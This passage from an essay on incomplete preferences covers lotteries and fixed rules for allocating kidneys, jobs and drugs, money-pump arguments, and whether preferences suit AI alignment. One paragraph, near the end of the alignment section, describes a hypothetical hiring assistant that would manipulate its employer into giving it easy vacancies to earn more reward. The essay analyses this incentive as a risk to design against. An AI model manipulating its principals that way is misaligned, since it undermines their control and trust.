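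Philosophers usually defend lotteries as fair to the candidates rather than as a way to manage the chooser's uncertainty. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from John Broome's idea that people have claims to a scarce good, based on need, merit or what they deserve. If two patients have equal claims to a kidney and a hospital simply picks one, it overrides the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives her a chance. Broome finds it implausible that this chance should drop from half to nothing if her claim is slightly weaker, so he proposes a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better chances.

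Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and each one's claim to it is proportional to her chance of surviving. A weighted lottery seems reasonable if their chances are 51% and 49%. But if the chances are 99% and 1%, the lottery will occasionally give the kidney to someone it almost certainly can't save. Jain and colleagues adapt this case from the philosopher Brad Hooker, who objects that this outcome would be very unfair to the patient with the stronger claim.

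Both lotteries lead to about one more death per 100 kidneys than always choosing the stronger patient, so the objection can't simply be that more people die under the second. In the first, the weaker patient wins 49% of the time and is 2 percentage points less likely to survive than the stronger one. In the second, she wins 1% of the time and is 98 points less likely to survive.

In response, Jain and colleagues propose drawing lots only among people near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss unemployment data, assuming that there was enough help for a quarter of people and that it should go to those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Giving help to the quarter with the highest predicted risk was correct about 63% of the time. Giving it outright to the top eighth, and having the next quarter draw lots for the remaining places, lowered that success rate by only 0.8%.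 Jain and colleagues add that some of this loss may not be real, because the predictions and people's claims to help are uncertain.

Lotteries matter more when many organisations use the same software. Jain and colleagues cite a figure that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools. If ten employers all applied the regret rule with the same range of weights, X would lose to someone like Y every time. If each employer held a fair draw instead, X's chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand.

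This argument can apply even when people have settled preferences, but it doesn't cover every case where they are undecided. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because defendants aren't competing with one another for release. A court shouldn't decide at random whether to detain someone, even if the public can't say whether a 60% risk justifies detention.

*Randomization vs. selection* shows that repeated lotteries between options people can't compare can also lose money. Suppose an employer can't compare two candidates, X and Y, and a £1,000 change in salary wouldn't change that. It tosses a coin between X at £50,000 and Y, and Y wins. Before Y signs, X asks for £51,000. The employer tosses again and X wins, so it pays an extra £1,000 for someone it could have hired at the lower salary. It could have avoided this by deliberately choosing Y and sticking to that choice. A single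 kidney allocation doesn't carry this risk, because nobody can reverse it and draw again.

### Do people accept lotteries?

People seem quite willing to leave decisions to chance when money is at stake, but life-and-death decisions are different. For monetary choices, Agranov and Ortoleva found in *Ranges of Randomization* that most participants chose to randomise in most of their questions.

Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, described a hospital with one intensive-care place and two crash victims, an old woman and the young man who had caused the crash. Asked to judge the arguments for saving each victim, 59% of students called them equally strong. But when other students were asked what to do, only 17% would toss a coin. In a version with one kidney, one patient was younger and the other had a better chance of a successful transplant. In that version, 53% judged the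 arguments equally strong and 26% would toss a coin.

These results make the kidney surveys harder to interpret. If about half of the people who consider the arguments equal avoid the coin, the number of coin flips may understate how often respondents were undecided. People who choose the coin simply because they like lotteries inflate that number, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Much of the resistance seems to be to the coin itself. In another round of the crash scenario, 30% of participants would toss a coin, but 67% would "use a random device" and 78% would give the victims an equal chance, even though tossing a coin does both. People also rated the coin toss as more acceptable when the doctor was related to one of the patients (5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.7). They may see a lottery mainly as protection against a biased decision-maker.

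In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 doses of vaccine for 1,000 nurses. Half read that the clinic would draw names from a container. The others read that an independent committee of doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most. Respondents rated how much they agreed that the method was appropriate, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee, and the committee was rated higher in every country. However, the committee had the nurses' medical histories, so people who prefer it might still accept a lottery between patients when no expert can tell who would benefit more.

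At least one large lottery for a scarce drug has been held. In December 2021, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a network of 35 hospitals, learned that it would receive 450 courses of an antibody drug that helps protect people with weak immune systems from COVID-19, but it had 10,834 patients in the highest-risk group alone. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how the network entered all of these patients automatically and entered those from the most deprived neighbourhoods twice. The second entry gave those patients roughly a 7% chance of winning instead of 3.6%. They made up 29% of the winners, compared with about 17% in simulated lotteries without the extra entries.

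Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug, mainly because the others declined it or didn't answer the phone. Just three of the 41 Black winners received it. So a lottery can equalise the chance of an offer without equalising the chance of treatment. The organisers also still had to make a value judgement when they decided that deprivation was worth one extra entry rather than none or five.

### A rule written in advance

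Before any case arises, a committee can write a tie-breaking rule, such as "the more skilled candidate gets the job" or "the patient who has waited longest gets the kidney". People can object to the rule before they know who will benefit, and can check later whether the software followed it.

But a tie-breaking rule supplies a preference that people didn't have. A rule that favours skill picks X, while a rule against any score below 2 picks Y, so whoever writes the rule makes the decision. Unlike a lottery, the rule also makes the same kind of person lose every tie.

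Even a rule that seems neutral can favour some people. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* compares how 33 American states distributed another scarce COVID-19 drug. Some supplied hospitals on request or first come, first served, while others used formulas based on the number of patients. The Pittsburgh network rejected first come, first served because it wouldn't give everyone a meaningful chance and would probably widen existing disparities.

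Fixed rules are more attractive where a lottery would be wrong. The US Supreme Court has described liberty before trial as the norm and detention as the exception. A court could apply that principle by releasing every defendant in the disputed band. This rule would still be a value judgement, but it would be public and defendants could challenge it.

### What an undecided human can add

If the system hands the case to a person, she may be undecided too, but she can still help if she is able to learn something new. A manager might call X's last employer and discover that the 1 for teamwork reflects a single bad project. She might also change the options, for example by giving X a job that involves less teamwork or finding the money to hire both candidates. If the candidates are on a par, she can commit to one of them, as Ruth Chang suggests.

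If she has no new facts and no power to change the options, most of what she adds is accountability, which people seem to value for its own sake. Keren and Teigen recount that the Michigan Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a judge who had tossed a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. In New York, another judge tossed a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. His critics objected to how he had chosen the sentence, but didn't claim that the sentence itself was wrong.

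When a judge gives reasons, other people can check them and appeal. The reasons are much less useful if she was torn, picked a side and found them afterwards. Keren and Teigen's results suggest that this may be common, since many people would apparently rather choose which victim to save than toss a coin, even when they think the arguments are equally strong. If asked why, they could easily cite a young man's longer life expectancy or an old woman's innocence.

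An undecided person's choice isn't random in the way a fair lottery is. Judges disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, and Jain and colleagues point out that social biases concentrate the bad outcomes of this inconsistency on marginalised groups. The Pittsburgh network rejected allocation by doctors' referrals partly because it feared such bias. If two people have equal claims and nobody can learn more, a draw that a named official supervises and is accountable for is probably fairer than that official's own choice.

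Referral may also serve the person who refers the case more than the people it affects. *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* summarises research showing that people are more willing to delegate when they fear regret or blame, or are choosing for others. A manager with the same fears may ask what the software would have done. The software should therefore tell her that the dispute is over whether skill deserves more than 57% of the weight, without giving a provisional favourite.

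### Matching the response to the cause

The right response depends on why people are undecided.

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| They lack facts about the options | Refer the case to someone who can get them |
| They haven't worked out the trade-off | Ask questions that could change the decision |
| They have a preference, but there is no time to learn it | Minimise worst-case regret |
| The options are equal, or nearly so | Draw lots or use a fixed rule |
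| They can't compare the options | Return both, then draw lots between equal claims or make a deliberate choice |
| Both options are bad | Refer the case to someone who can look for a third |
| They don't want to play God | Use a lottery or rule that a public body has approved |

A system usually won't know at first why people are undecided, and there may be several reasons. For the hiring panel, it makes sense to ask about the two imaginary candidates first, since that takes a minute and may settle the matter. If the members answer confidently but differently, they need a vote. If they all say they can't compare those two either, further questions of the same kind are unlikely to help. The employer could then look for more facts about X and Y and, if it finds none that matter, draw lots between them.

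## If preferences are incomplete, are they still the right target for alignment?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in line with human values, and most use people's preferences as the target. Using lotteries or follow-up questions keeps that target and works around the gaps in people's preferences. But some philosophers consider these gaps a defect, in which case a system might as well repair them. Others think the gaps are one sign that preferences were the wrong target.

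### Paying for the same pharmacist

The main argument that incomplete preferences are a defect is that they can cost you money. Take the hospital manager who can't compare Ana and Ben, her two finalists for a pharmacist's job. Suppose a recruitment agency has found her Ana at no charge, and tells her in advance that it will make two offers:

1. The agency offers to replace Ana with Ben, free. The manager doesn't prefer Ana to Ben, so nothing in her preferences tells her to refuse. She accepts.
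2. The agency offers to swap Ben back for Ana, for £1,000. The manager would rather have Ana without the fee, but £1,000 is too little to settle the comparison with Ben. Again nothing tells her to refuse, and she accepts.

She now has Ana and is £1,000 poorer, although she could have kept Ana for nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump. If she had considered Ana and Ben exactly equal, she would have turned down the second offer, because she would have preferred keeping Ben to paying a fee for Ana.

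However, she could refuse either swap without going against any of her preferences, so the agency can't count on a profit. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this and constructs a longer sequence of offers that he thinks does force the loss. The manager again starts with Ana at no charge, and the offers end as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
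|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, with a £1,000 fee | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Ana, with a £2,000 fee | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Ben, no fee | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Ben, with a £1,000 fee | Ana, no fee |

Assume that none of these fees is large enough to settle the comparison between Ana and Ben. The manager works backwards, predicting her later choices before she makes the earlier ones. At offer 4 she can't compare the two outcomes, so she might choose either. At offer 3 she can have Ben for free. If she declines, she may end up with Ben and a fee, which is worse, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to Ben. Gustafsson argues that she shouldn't risk a worse outcome when she has no chance of a better one, so she would accept offer 3.

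Offer 2 is therefore a choice between Ana with a £2,000 fee and Ben for free. She can't compare these, so she might choose either one. If she declines offer 1, then, she may end up paying £2,000 for Ana, and she can't get anything she prefers to Ana with a £1,000 fee. By the same rule, she accepts offer 1 and pays £1,000 straight away for Ana, whom she already had.

### Remembering and planning ahead

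The obvious reply is that she should decline all four offers. Gustafsson's argument works only if her past refusals don't affect what she may do at offer 4, and Thornley (2023) rejects that assumption in *There are no coherence theorems*. He proposes that she should never choose anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, a manager who has declined Ben for free can't later accept Ben with a fee, so she keeps Ana at offer 4. Since she can predict this, she has no reason to pay at offer 1.

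Thornley shows that the rule never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can work backwards. Suppose she can take A now or wait and choose between B and C. She should wait only if at least one of them isn't worse than A. The rule could make her act against her preferences only if it forbade B for being worse than A and left her with C, which is worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so she wouldn't have waited.

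Without the assumption of advance knowledge, the rule can fail. Suppose she turns Ana down for Ben, and Ben unexpectedly demands £20,000 more, which makes him clearly worse than Ana with a £1,000 fee. Both remaining options are now worse than Ana without a fee, so the rule forbids both. It would be sensible to break the rule and pay the £1,000 to hire Ana.

The rule also makes choices depend on history. A manager who once turned Ana down when she was available without payment must keep Ben rather than pay to get her back, while a colleague with the same preferences who has just taken over the file may do either. Gustafsson regards this as a sunk-cost mistake, because the option of having Ana without paying is gone and should not affect the choice between the options that remain.

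Planning ahead has a similar problem. The manager could decide at the start to keep Ana, and stick to that plan unless she comes to prefer something else. This blocks the pump, but Gustafsson doubts that the manager would be irrational to abandon the plan at offer 4, since she doesn't prefer Ana to Ben with a fee. If she makes herself stick to it by coming to prefer Ana, she has filled the gap in her preferences, which he would say proves his point.

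His objection is less troubling for software, which can store a list of refused options and check it whenever a new offer arrives. Thornley's question is also different, because he asks whether advanced AI systems will in fact have complete preferences. A system that can easily avoid the money pump has little reason to acquire them.

Following the rule fills some of the gaps in a manager's preferences, but not all of them. Once she has turned down Ana, she must treat Ben as better than Ana with a fee. But if the agency offered her Ana with a £1,000 discount, she could still choose either pharmacist. Which gaps are filled depends on the order of the offers, which is unrelated to how good the pharmacists are.

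Even a sound money-pump argument would do little to help someone design a decision system. Any consistent ranking that counts a fee as a cost is safe from the pump, including one that puts Ana first because her name comes first in the alphabet. So the argument is a reason to have some complete ranking, but not to trust the one a model extracts from forced choices. The argument also applies however unlikely the pump's offers are. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they would lead to trouble, but a hospital has to worry about the situations it will actually face.

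Incomplete preferences cause another problem, which memory doesn't solve. Suppose a respondent judges patients by two standards, and three patients score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). She can't compare the third with either of the others. She is then offered a coin toss between the first two. If she values a gamble by its average score on each standard, as theories with several utility functions usually assume, the toss is worth (5, 5) and beats the third patient on both. She therefore prefers the toss to the third patient, although she doesn't prefer either of its possible results to that patient.

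With a single utility this can't happen, because a gamble's average is never higher than its best result. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that the problem is general. Negative Dominance is the principle that you shouldn't prefer a gamble unless you prefer at least one of its results to a possible result of the alternative. Independence is the principle that a preference between two options should hold when you mix each of them with the same chance of a third. Preferences that are incomplete over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both. The paper takes this as a reason to look for a theory without Independence rather than to make preferences complete.

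### Keeping preferences as the target

If being undecided is not irrational, designers shouldn't assume that a system can choose better than an undecided person. McElfresh and colleagues conclude from this only that researchers should measure and model indecision. They argue that systems in courts, hiring and medicine affect people's lives and so should act in line with human values, that researchers learn about those values through preferences, and that the usual methods misrecord people who would rather not choose.

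Suppose a respondent can't choose between patients A and B from the first worked example, where A is younger but B drinks less and has a dependent child. A system built on McElfresh and colleagues' advice would learn that she can't choose, instead of scoring B slightly higher.

That is clearly an improvement, but it leaves the system without a preference to follow in the cases people find hardest. It also assumes that a preference is a good guide to the values behind it, yet in the interviews about kidney allocation, people counted drinking against a patient for quite different reasons.

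### Standards that suit the job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences should be replaced as the target of alignment, partly because they can be incomplete. The reward that a learning system maximises, like a utility function, can't represent two options as incomparable. But people can't always put their values on one scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. One number per option can therefore only approximate what people want. If a system treats the approximation as exact, it may push people towards one career or one kind of society before they have formed a preference.

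This part of the argument doesn't require giving up preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves list ways to represent incomplete ones, such as a reward with several components or a range of utilities for each option.

The case Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make for a new target depends more on their other premises, which are that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences vary with context, change over time and are sometimes morally unacceptable. They suggest modelling the process in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate concepts, such as need or fairness. She then weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, leaving gaps where she can't, and finally she decides. Such a model might predict what she would say about a new kind of patient, because it would include some of her reasons.

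Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the target should be the standards that suit a system's role, negotiated by everyone with a stake. They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Annotators who compare a chatbot's replies mostly judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they would enjoy, so their answers are evidence about a standard. For judgements of harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, which in kidney allocation would presumably mean patients on dialysis rather than survey workers.

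The standard for a general-purpose assistant is what we would expect of a good assistant. It knows that some choices are hard, doesn't pretend to know which option is better, and helps the person make an informed choice. If a surgeon asked it about patients A and B, it would explain how they differ and leave the decision to her.

The proposal is harder to apply to software that allocates the kidney itself. A transplant network can agree to ignore race, favour urgent cases and consider survival. But it still has to decide how much weight to give survival relative to urgency, and people may be as undecided about that when negotiating a standard as when answering a survey.

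Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a use for incomplete preferences in the AI system itself. Suppose a hiring assistant earns more reward for filling easy vacancies than hard ones. If it adds up its rewards across vacancies, it has an incentive to persuade the employer to give it easy ones. Building on Thornley's work, they propose that a system should have complete preferences about how to do each job but none about which job it gets. It would then have no reason to manipulate the employer. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

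### Can a system recognise a hard choice?

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that preferences are an unreliable target but thinks their alternative fails for a similar reason. His argument starts with AI agents that combine several objectives into a single weighted score, an approach with the limit that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe.

Other agents use Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another dominates it. This can't identify hard choices either, because it also keeps both options in some easy ones. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates, since only one includes cake, but the choice isn't hard. Similarly, the method would keep both a 25-year-old who has two drinks a day and an otherwise identical 70-year-old who has one. It also keeps both patients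 A and B, though most people would find choosing between those two much harder.

Data about people's choices don't fill this gap. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference only after more thought, but the data look the same as if they had preferred Lisbon all along. Wang concludes that preference data can't reveal people's values in hard choices, because there was no preference to record.

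The argument is convincing for a single score and for forced choices, but Wang's own proposal shows that the limit isn't general. He suggests giving an agent several scores with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard when the scores rank the options differently. In the worked example, patient A leads by 0.8 on age and patient B leads by 1.1 on drinking and dependents together. If one score gives age 40% of the weight and another gives it 70%, B ranks higher on the first and A on the second, so the agent reports a hard choice. It still reports one if A has one drink fewer. The 25-year-old ranks above the 70-year-old on both scores, so the agent reports a preference. An agent built entirely from score-maximisers can therefore tell the two pairs apart, although Wang hasn't tested the idea on a real system.

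Somebody has to supply the range of weights. Wang doubts that surveys could, because respondents would have to distinguish options they can't compare from options that are equal or that they are unsure about, and he thinks few people have that expertise. He adds that relying on experts would be undemocratic. He may be too pessimistic, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could mostly tell a tie from not knowing, and the small-improvement test doesn't require respondents to know any philosophy. But neither approach has been shown to work for moral choices on a large scale.

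In a brief reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Wang says that standards for a role can also lead to hard choices, which block alignment to those standards too. (He also says that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat incommensurability as "bounded rationality", but their paper discusses the limits of human reasoning separately and argues that rational people can have incomplete preferences.) His objection to role standards holds in the kidney case. "Save as many years of life as possible" favours patient A, "protect children who depend on the patient" favours patient B, and the role of a transplant programme doesn't determine which matters more.

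But some roles do include priorities, such as a court's presumption in favour of liberty before trial. A standard can also include guidance for hard choices, as the standard for a good assistant does. Wang's objection therefore counts against standards meant to rank every pair of options, but much less against standards for how a system should behave when no ranking is available.

For Wang, recognising a hard choice is only half of the problem, and resolving it is the other half. People can sometimes resolve one by reconsidering what they care about, as Sartre's pupil might if he thought about his mother and the war until he came to prefer one course. Wang argues that no current AI system can revise its own objectives this freely, and he is unsure whether anyone should build one that can. Hospital software that resolved its own hard choices, for example, might come to give more weight to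 a patient's dependents than to a patient's youth without anyone having agreed to it.

### A complete ranking as an approximation

The kidney has to go to someone whatever the target is, so a designer might defend a complete ranking as a useful approximation. Suppose the ranking keeps every preference people have and fills the gaps consistently. It will then never choose a patient whom people consider worse than another candidate, so all its choices are good enough by Amartya Sen's standard. The ranking is also compact, whereas a list of all the comparisons people had made would be enormous and would give no guidance about a new patient.

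Both sets of critics accept part of this defence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Wang points out that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice to the driver.

He also describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. One policy ranks all candidates nationwide by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Each policy gives the software a complete ranking as soon as a liver arrives. The hard choice is between policies, because sharing livers more widely makes access fairer but means longer journeys. The researchers identified policies that were worse than another in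 every respect, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

This seems the right place for a complete ranking, since policymakers know they are making a value judgement and have time to discuss it. That doesn't mean the public had a complete ranking all along.

The defence also depends on the ranking preserving the preferences people do have, which a model fitted to forced choices may not do. The recruiter who broke ties in favour of her own university got a model that rejected applicants she would easily have chosen. Designers can check for this by collecting pairs where people express a firm preference even though they are free to decline, then counting how often the ranking reverses it. They should also record which parts of the ranking came from people and which parts they filled in themselves. Otherwise, anyone who trains a new system on the old one's decisions will mistake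 both for what the public wanted.
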